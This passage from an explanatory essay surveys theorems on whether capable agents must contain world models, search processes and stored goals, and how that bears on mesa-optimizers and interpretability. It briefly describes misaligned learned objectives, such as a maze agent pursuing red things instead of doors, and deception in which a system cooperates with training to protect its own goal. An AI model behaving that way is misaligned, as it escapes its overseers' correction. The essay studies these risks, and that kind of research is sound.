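
The 2025 proof assumes that the policy never chooses at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. If the policy can choose at random, δ must be below 1/2, because a policy that tosses a coin for every bet wins half the time, which is always at least half of the best achievable, and its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes also proves that bets on runs, like those in the experiment, are enough to recover the model, with an error that shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n.

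Partial observability means that the policy sees only part of the environment's state, as a card player sees only one hand. Cifuentes's theorem holds even for a policy that sees nothing at all, because the goals refer to the true state and have no time limit. A blindfolded robot that wanders at random will eventually have pushed the door ten times, so only its first bet requires any knowledge. It may win without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result fails if goals refer to observations instead, and may fail if slow success counts for less. Since most real tasks reward speed, the theorem seems to have little bearing on how a policy copes with hidden states in practice.

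In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav take another approach to partially observable environments (POMDPs). They assume that a tester can restart the environment and recreate the same history repeatedly. Under this assumption, a policy that is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts the agent's observations. Imperfect restarts add only a small, bounded error.

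### Low regret on average

All these results require a policy to do well on every goal in some set. Nayebi asks only for low average regret over a chosen distribution of bets, and also allows random choices. His central lemma concerns a single bet for or against an event. Let m, the margin, be the distance between the event's probability and 1/2, and let w be the probability that the policy makes the worse bet. Then its regret is

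δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the event has a 75% chance, the margin is 0.25 and the fraction is 2/3. With a regret of 0.02, the agent therefore makes the wrong bet at most 3% of the time, and this limit falls as the margin grows. If the event has a 51% chance, the agent can make the wrong bet about half the time with the same regret, because that bet wins almost as often as the right one. Low regret guarantees correct predictions only about events that are clearly likely or clearly unlikely.

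A tester will also learn very little if most of the bets are close to coin-flips. For example, if only a tenth of the bets have a margin of 0.25 or more, an average regret of 0.02 allows up to 30% probability on the wrong side of those bets.

When the policy sees the full state, Nayebi recovers transition probabilities from bets like the one on the door. But his bound on the average error includes a regret term that doesn't shrink with more tries. If the average regret is 0.02, the bound never falls below 0.02, whereas the 2025 bound shrinks to zero for any δ below 1. This limit seems reasonable given the weaker assumption, since a policy that does well on average may be completely wrong about a few transitions however long the goals are.

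Policies that do well on these tasks reveal what actions will do, but Nayebi also shows that even a perfect score generally doesn't reveal what another action would have done instead. Imagine two lamps, each with a left and a right button. The first lights if a hidden coin toss lands heads, whichever button someone presses. The second lights on heads if they press left and on tails if they press right. Each button lights each lamp half the time, so no bet on what a button will do can distinguish the lamps. But if the left button has just lit the lamp, the right button would also have lit the first lamp and would have left the second dark.

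### What memory has to keep apart

For partially observable environments, Nayebi uses tests that each pair a fixed sequence of actions with an event that may occur in the resulting observations. The policy bets on whether the event will occur, and its bet doesn't change the actions. These tasks test only prediction, so the result that success requires predictive information is unsurprising and less interesting than his theorem about memory.

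Suppose two floors of a building look identical to a robot, but the button by the lift works 75% of the time on one floor and 25% of the time on the other. If the robot's memory is the same on both floors, it bets the same way on whether the button will work, and a bet that is right for one floor is wrong for the other. Its regret, averaged over the two floors, is therefore at least 1/3. To get lower average regret, the robot must remember which floor it is on.

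More generally, a tester can draw pairs of histories that end in the same observation, along with a test for each pair. If average regret is 0.02, then in at most 6% of draws can the two histories leave the agent with the same memory while the test calls for opposite bets at a margin of at least 0.25. Wentworth's theorem about the courier assumes optimal decisions to show that two memories must differ. Nayebi proves a version of this for imperfect policies.

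Even so, a tester can't always infer the predictions from the bets. Suppose a hidden, biased coin has already determined whether a screen will show 0 forever or 1 forever. If 0 has a 60% chance, the best policy bets on every event that includes the all-0 sequence and against every other event. It makes the same bets if 0 has a 90% chance. With the door, the tester could find the probability by asking about repeated pushes, but this coin is tossed only once. Restarts of the kind Goyal and Yadav assume would allow new tosses.

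Nayebi solves this by offering the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. As the tester raises that chance, the best policy switches to the lottery once the chance exceeds the event's probability. With ten evenly spaced lotteries, the tester can estimate the probability from an optimal policy's choices with a root-mean-square error of at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.02 raises that bound to about 0.21, so the guarantee is useful only when regret is very low.

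### "Informational modularity"

Nayebi applies the memory theorem to tests that fall into separate blocks, and calls the result informational modularity. If half of a household robot's tests are about cooking and half are about navigation, low regret overall implies fairly low regret in each half, so the robot's memory must keep most of the distinctions that matter for each. With an average regret of 0.02 and a margin of 0.25, confusions can affect at most 12% of the draws in either block. If cooking made up only 5% of the tests, the bound would exceed 100% and wouldn't rule out the robot forgetting everything about cooking.

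None of this requires separate modules. A single number that recorded the robot's whole history would satisfy both blocks, as would a neural network that mixed cooking and navigation in every neuron. Wentworth's kind of modularity concerns how the parts of a system interact, while Nayebi's result concerns only which histories the memory distinguishes. In his discussion, Nayebi goes beyond his proof by listing "modular specialization" among the features to expect in capable systems. He also likens variables that track the current type of situation to emotions, but the proof only requires the memory to distinguish situations that call for opposite bets, not to have a separate variable that does so.

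### A model encoded and a model used

The 2025 theorem falls short of Wentworth's standard, which excludes results about behavioral equivalence. The theorem's procedure for recovering a world model uses only the policy's choices, so it recovers the same model from any two policies that always make the same choices, even if they work differently inside.

A lookup table that met the performance bound would also contain a world model. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. If each bet involves 50 tries, k can take 51 values, so a table of opening bets needs 102,000 one-bit entries. Another policy could store only the 2,000 values of k at which to switch bets, at 6 bits each, and compare them with the k in the goal. That takes 12,000 bits and a short program. Both policies make the same opening bets, but the shorter one stores something much more like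 a world model. It might still use those numbers only to choose bets and never to plan a route.

Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they prove the existence of a model encoded in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". Knowing that the model exists is enough for some purposes. For example, they suggest that supervisors could extract a model from a capable system and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe. The recovered probabilities would be useful for this whether or not the system uses them, because they describe the actual environment.

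The theorem is still stronger than the older results. A coherence theorem may assign beliefs even to a policy that acts at random, and the Good Regulator theorem counts a constant policy as a model, but neither policy would do well on these bets. Nayebi's theorems also allow for hidden states, as Wentworth required, and restrict the policy's internal memory, but they don't determine what form the memory takes or how the policy uses it.

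Another problem is exponential growth, which Wentworth ruled out. An environment with 100 on-off switches has 2^100 states, far too many to test one transition at a time. A limit on description length would favor policies that store probabilities compactly, as in the 20-state example, but none of these theorems includes such a limit. They also don't show that a short policy must keep its model in a distinct part that a search process could query.

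Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it uses a world model. They can change its representation of the world's state and see whether its actions change to match.

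## Search, goals and the argument about mesa-optimizers

None of the theorems about information and world models requires a policy to search for plans or store a goal. The usual argument for expecting capable systems to do both is informal and based on program length. One program that solves many kinds of problem can be much shorter than all the separate solutions combined.

### One search process for many problems

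*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (Wentworth, 2022) begins with a man whose odd jobs over two years included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and getting books to other countries by Christmas. He did most of these jobs only once, so he can't have learned a separate method for each. Wentworth infers that people have a general process, which he calls search, that takes in a problem and returns a plan.

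Someone with a busy week who needs groceries will look for a free hour first, because that rules out most of the possible plans, and then choose a store near where they'll be. Wentworth calls this problem relaxation, which means ignoring most of the constraints, solving the easier problem that remains, and using its solution as a guide to the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, so a searcher can start with the passages that reduce its straight-line distance to the exit. Such rules of thumb also tend to carry over between goals. For a person with little spare time, checking the calendar first also helps when planning a workout or a vacation.

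How much space a general search process saves depends on the number of goals. Suppose a region has 1,000 towns and 3,000 roads of equal length, with six roads meeting at each town. A driver who only ever goes to one town can store a table of which road to take from each of the others. At 3 bits per town, the table takes about 3,000 bits. A map takes about 60,000 bits, because each road needs the names of two towns at 10 bits each. But tables for all 1,000 destinations take about 3 million bits, while the same map covers them all with the addition of a route-finding program. The map and program together become smaller than the tables somewhere above 20 destinations, depending on the length of the program.

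A system with only one final goal may still have many smaller ones. A program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento. It can call itself to solve these smaller problems, but only if it accepts different destinations. Wentworth therefore expects training to favor search processes that accept new goals over those with a single built-in objective. Thane Ruthenis added, and Wentworth agreed, that systems keep meeting new problems and that failure is sometimes fatal, which selects for generality directly.

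It is more doubtful that being shorter makes a policy more likely to come out of training. Wentworth argues that a policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, and so takes up more of the space of possible networks. For example, if each needed parameter must fall within a particular tenth of its range, a policy that needs 10 parameters fills one part in 10^10 of the space, and a policy that needs 20 fills one part in 10^20.

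Ivan Vendrov objected that neural networks generalize because training penalizes large weights, and that small weights are not the same as a short program. He added that engineers could shrink large language models only about twofold before performance fell sharply, whereas he would expect a factor of 10 to 100 if most parameters were free. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the directions free is already a lot, and that those directions may not line up with individual deletable parameters. He had some mathematics suggesting that preferring small weights may be nearly equivalent to preferring simple programs. Even if he is right, training may not prefer a search program to a moderately compact set of heuristics. Vendrov still found the argument from problem relaxation strong, and it moved him towards expecting search.

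### A planner with no stored model

In the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint objected to the separation between searching and modeling. He gave a recipe that takes an agent that first models the world and then plans, and turns it into one that reaches the same plan without ever storing an overall model. The recipe assumes that the original agent models and plans by gradient descent, making repeated small changes in whatever direction helps most.

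1. Start with any plan.
2. Sample a number of possible world models and score each by how well it fits the evidence.
3. For each model, find the small change that would most improve the plan if that model were true. Apply the change in proportion to the model's score.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new plan and a new sample of models.

Suppose a train journey takes either 20 or 40 minutes, and the evidence makes 20 minutes three times as likely. The plan is the number of minutes to allow, and the penalty for a mistake is the square of its size. An ordinary agent would store the probabilities, 75% and 25%, and calculate that the best plan is 25 minutes. In Flint's version, the 20-minute models pull the plan towards 20, while the 40-minute models pull it towards 40 with a third of the weight. The pulls balance at 25 minutes, where 0.75 × 5 equals 0.25 × 15. The agent's memory then contains 25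 but not the probabilities.

This planner still does some modeling, since it scores models against the evidence in every round. But it lacks a lasting data structure that holds its overall beliefs, which Wentworth's definition of a world model requires. Flint suspected that he could mix modeling and planning further, until nobody could say objectively whether the program formed a model.

The recipe works only while the agent still has the evidence. Wentworth's courier must throw away the traffic reports before learning the address and cannot score any models afterwards, so the courier's memory has to hold whatever matters about the roads. A planner that keeps the evidence can start again for each new goal, but this takes a lot of computation. With 1,000 candidate models and 100 rounds, trying every model in each round takes 100,000 scorings per goal. Scoring each model once and keeping the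 results would take less computation, but a stored list of scores is a probability distribution over models, which is a world model.

Flint granted that his version would generally need more computation, and said it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version must separate modeling from planning. The stored-scores example makes this plausible, but a proof would have to rule out every efficient way of mixing the two, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

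### Optimizers that training might produce

These questions matter for AI safety largely because of an argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Training is a search through possible networks for one that scores well on an objective the programmers chose. If the resulting network also searches for outputs that score well on an objective represented inside it, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The definition depends only on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the designer did the searching.

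Wentworth's compression argument comes from the argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" that training can select for mesa-optimizers. A list of the turns through a maze gets longer as the maze does, while a program that can search any maze stays the same length. Training that favors short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if it uses only one long maze.

They also give a model of when search pays off. It measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on a system that will face N situations, each of which needs a different policy. Producing a system that can do x bits of search for itself in any situation costs f(x) bits, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

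(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Suppose P is 1,000 and each bit of search ability costs 10 bits of training. With 5 situations, training without search provides 200 bits for each, while spending everything on search provides only 100. With 100 situations, training without search provides 10 bits for each, and search still provides 100. The balance tips at 10 situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes most of what a theorem would have to prove. The wall-following robot uses one rule in every loop-free maze, so a million such mazes count as one situation for it. The model leaves open whether richer environments also allow such shortcuts, which is the agent-like structure problem again. It also assumes that training can find a search program with a fixed amount of optimization. In practice, gradient descent makes small improvements, and a search algorithm may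 not improve performance until a large part of it is in place.

Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on program length to favor mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavor them, since a system with little time to run does better with answers worked out during training. This makes a theorem linking behavior to structure harder to state. Flint's planner and his slow evolutionary robot-builder are both reasons to limit computation, but a limit tight enough to exclude them might also exclude search. Some tasks may also require search however tight the limit, because predicting what people will do may require running something like their own search.

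### What survives without search

A proof that robust success requires search and a represented goal would support the 2019 argument's premise that sufficiently capable systems will be mesa-optimizers, but not its premise that a system's mesa-objective may differ from the objective used in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the second premise with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to look for doors or for red things, and either would score perfectly in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that learned to look for red things would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

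This failure doesn't require search. In simple mazes, a policy that turns towards the nearest patch of red and moves forward would make the same mistake. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski uses the term "mesa-controller" for any learned policy that effectively steers towards an objective, whether by search, thermostat-like rules or memorized moves. He argues that a mesa-controller as effective as a mesa-optimizer is equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. He also doubts that a natural line separates search from everything else. For example, Newton's method still repeats its steps, calculus can go straight to a solution, and a decision tree is close to a lookup table but still generalizes somewhat.

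Richard Ngo objected that the term covers every highly competent policy. Demski then narrowed it to exclude completely short-sighted policies, such as a system that answers each question well without steering anything beyond its answer. He wasn't sure how to define this, though.

A stored goal may matter more than search. Demski points out that if a system has picked up one harmful habit, there is little reason to expect it to pick up others that push in the same direction. A stored goal would make such habits more likely, and would let the system pursue the wrong outcome by new means when the old ones fail. A stored goal is also important in one account of deception, in which a system cooperates with its training to protect a goal of its own. Proving that stored goals are unnecessary would weaken this account considerably, but proving that search is unnecessary would not, because a system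 can store a goal and use it without searching. Accidents and narrowly wrong habits would remain possible in either case.

People usually use counting arguments to judge how likely training is to produce such systems. They consider all the models that would do well in training and reason that if most of them are, say, mesa-optimizers, training will probably produce one. Altair thinks this is a good way to reason, and hopes that work on the setup in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* will formalize the counting.

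A formal count would need to give each program a weight. Suppose the rule "go to red things" is 20 bits shorter than "go to doors". If every extra bit halves a program's weight, the red rule is about a million times as likely. If training favors small network parameters over short programs, the ratio could be very different or even reversed. So a formal count won't predict much about real training until someone settles the question Vendrov and Bushnaq disagreed on.

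### A planner in a Sokoban network

There is direct evidence that training can produce a planner without anyone designing one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network has no explicit world model or planning algorithm, but it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Earlier researchers had found that networks of this design play better with extra time to compute, but clever heuristics might produce the same improvement.

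After training the network on 250 million moves, Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside it using probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again, and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would move off it, and in which direction. Each probe read only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network held for that square and had 160 adjustable parameters, so it could do little to work out the answer itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly.

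On a whole board, the predictions usually form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched several of these routes develop at once over successive rounds, growing forward from boxes and backward from targets. Sometimes the network dropped a blocked route and found a longer one. When they made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 more rounds, the routes predicted the network's later moves more accurately.

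They then tested whether the network acts on these routes. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. In each level, they altered the network's internal activity to represent the short route as one it would never use and to steer it towards the start of the long one. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the whole level by the long route. They used 200 levels to test the player's route and 200 to test a box's route. As a control, they repeated the test with random changes of similar size.

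| Layer altered | Player's route | Player's route, random changes | Box's route | Box's route, random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls are noisy. For the player's route, their success rate had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points across sets of random changes. Still, the differences are large, especially in the third layer, and are good evidence that the network uses the routes when choosing its moves. The evidence that it evaluates routes before accepting them is weaker because it consists mainly of individual examples.

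The network does not clearly have the separate parts that Wentworth describes. Its prediction that a box will leave a square by moving right is both a forecast about the environment and a step in its plan. Bush and colleagues did not isolate a world model that a search process queries, so this network may be closer to Flint's picture, in which modeling and planning are mixed together.

Finding one network that plans also doesn't show that success requires planning. A network that played equally well without a planner would refute that claim for Sokoban, and the experiments don't rule one out. The 2022 statement is about probability, so testing it would require checking many networks of different sizes to see whether the proportion with planners approaches 1. The Sokoban network also had advantages. Its layers line up with the grid and it carries information from one round to the next, which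 Hubinger and colleagues expected to make search easier to learn. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a network of another design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, and Jenner and colleagues had found evidence of look-ahead in a chess network in 2024. But Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Failing to find a planner would be harder to interpret than finding one. Probes detect only what researchers think to look for, so they could miss a network that plans using representations nobody has tested for. *Searching for Search* also points out that nobody has a clear account of what search is.

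### Where the goal is

Even if a system clearly plans, it may not have goals of its own. The theorems that recover a world model from behavior assume that a tester supplies the goal. The policy must distinguish between goals because different goals require different actions, but in the table of opening bets for the 20-state environment, the goal only selects a row. The policy also doesn't have to keep the tester's goal after the task ends.

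One could instead try to infer a goal from behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by finding a reward function that the observed actions would maximize. Hubinger and colleagues call the result the behavioral objective, and distinguish it from the mesa-objective, which the system uses in its search. Every system has a behavioral objective, even a bottle cap, because a reward function can assign 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to anything else. *Selection vs Control* notes that for systems like thermostats, which steer without searching, an analyst may have to infer the utility function, and that none is uniquely correct.

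More tests can narrow the possible explanations for the maze agent's behavior. For example, testing it in a maze with blue doors and red furniture would show whether it goes to doors or to red things. But if it goes to red things, it may have a stored goal or just a rule for turning towards red, and both can produce the same path.

Finding a search process would not settle this either. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that. *Convergence Towards World-Models* describes how a system could search without having a coherent objective. It might develop many heuristics, each with its own small target, and save memory by having them all share one planner. It would then pursue a mixture of targets, perhaps inconsistently, as different heuristics took control.

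A better test would change the supposed goal inside the network and check whether the network competently pursues the new one in unfamiliar situations. If Wentworth is right that training favors search processes that accept new goals, such a change should be possible in capable systems. The Sokoban experiments changed the network's route but not its goal, since an attempt counted as a success only if every box still reached a target. The targets are visible on the board, so the network may have learned to build routes backward from them without storing the goal anywhere else.
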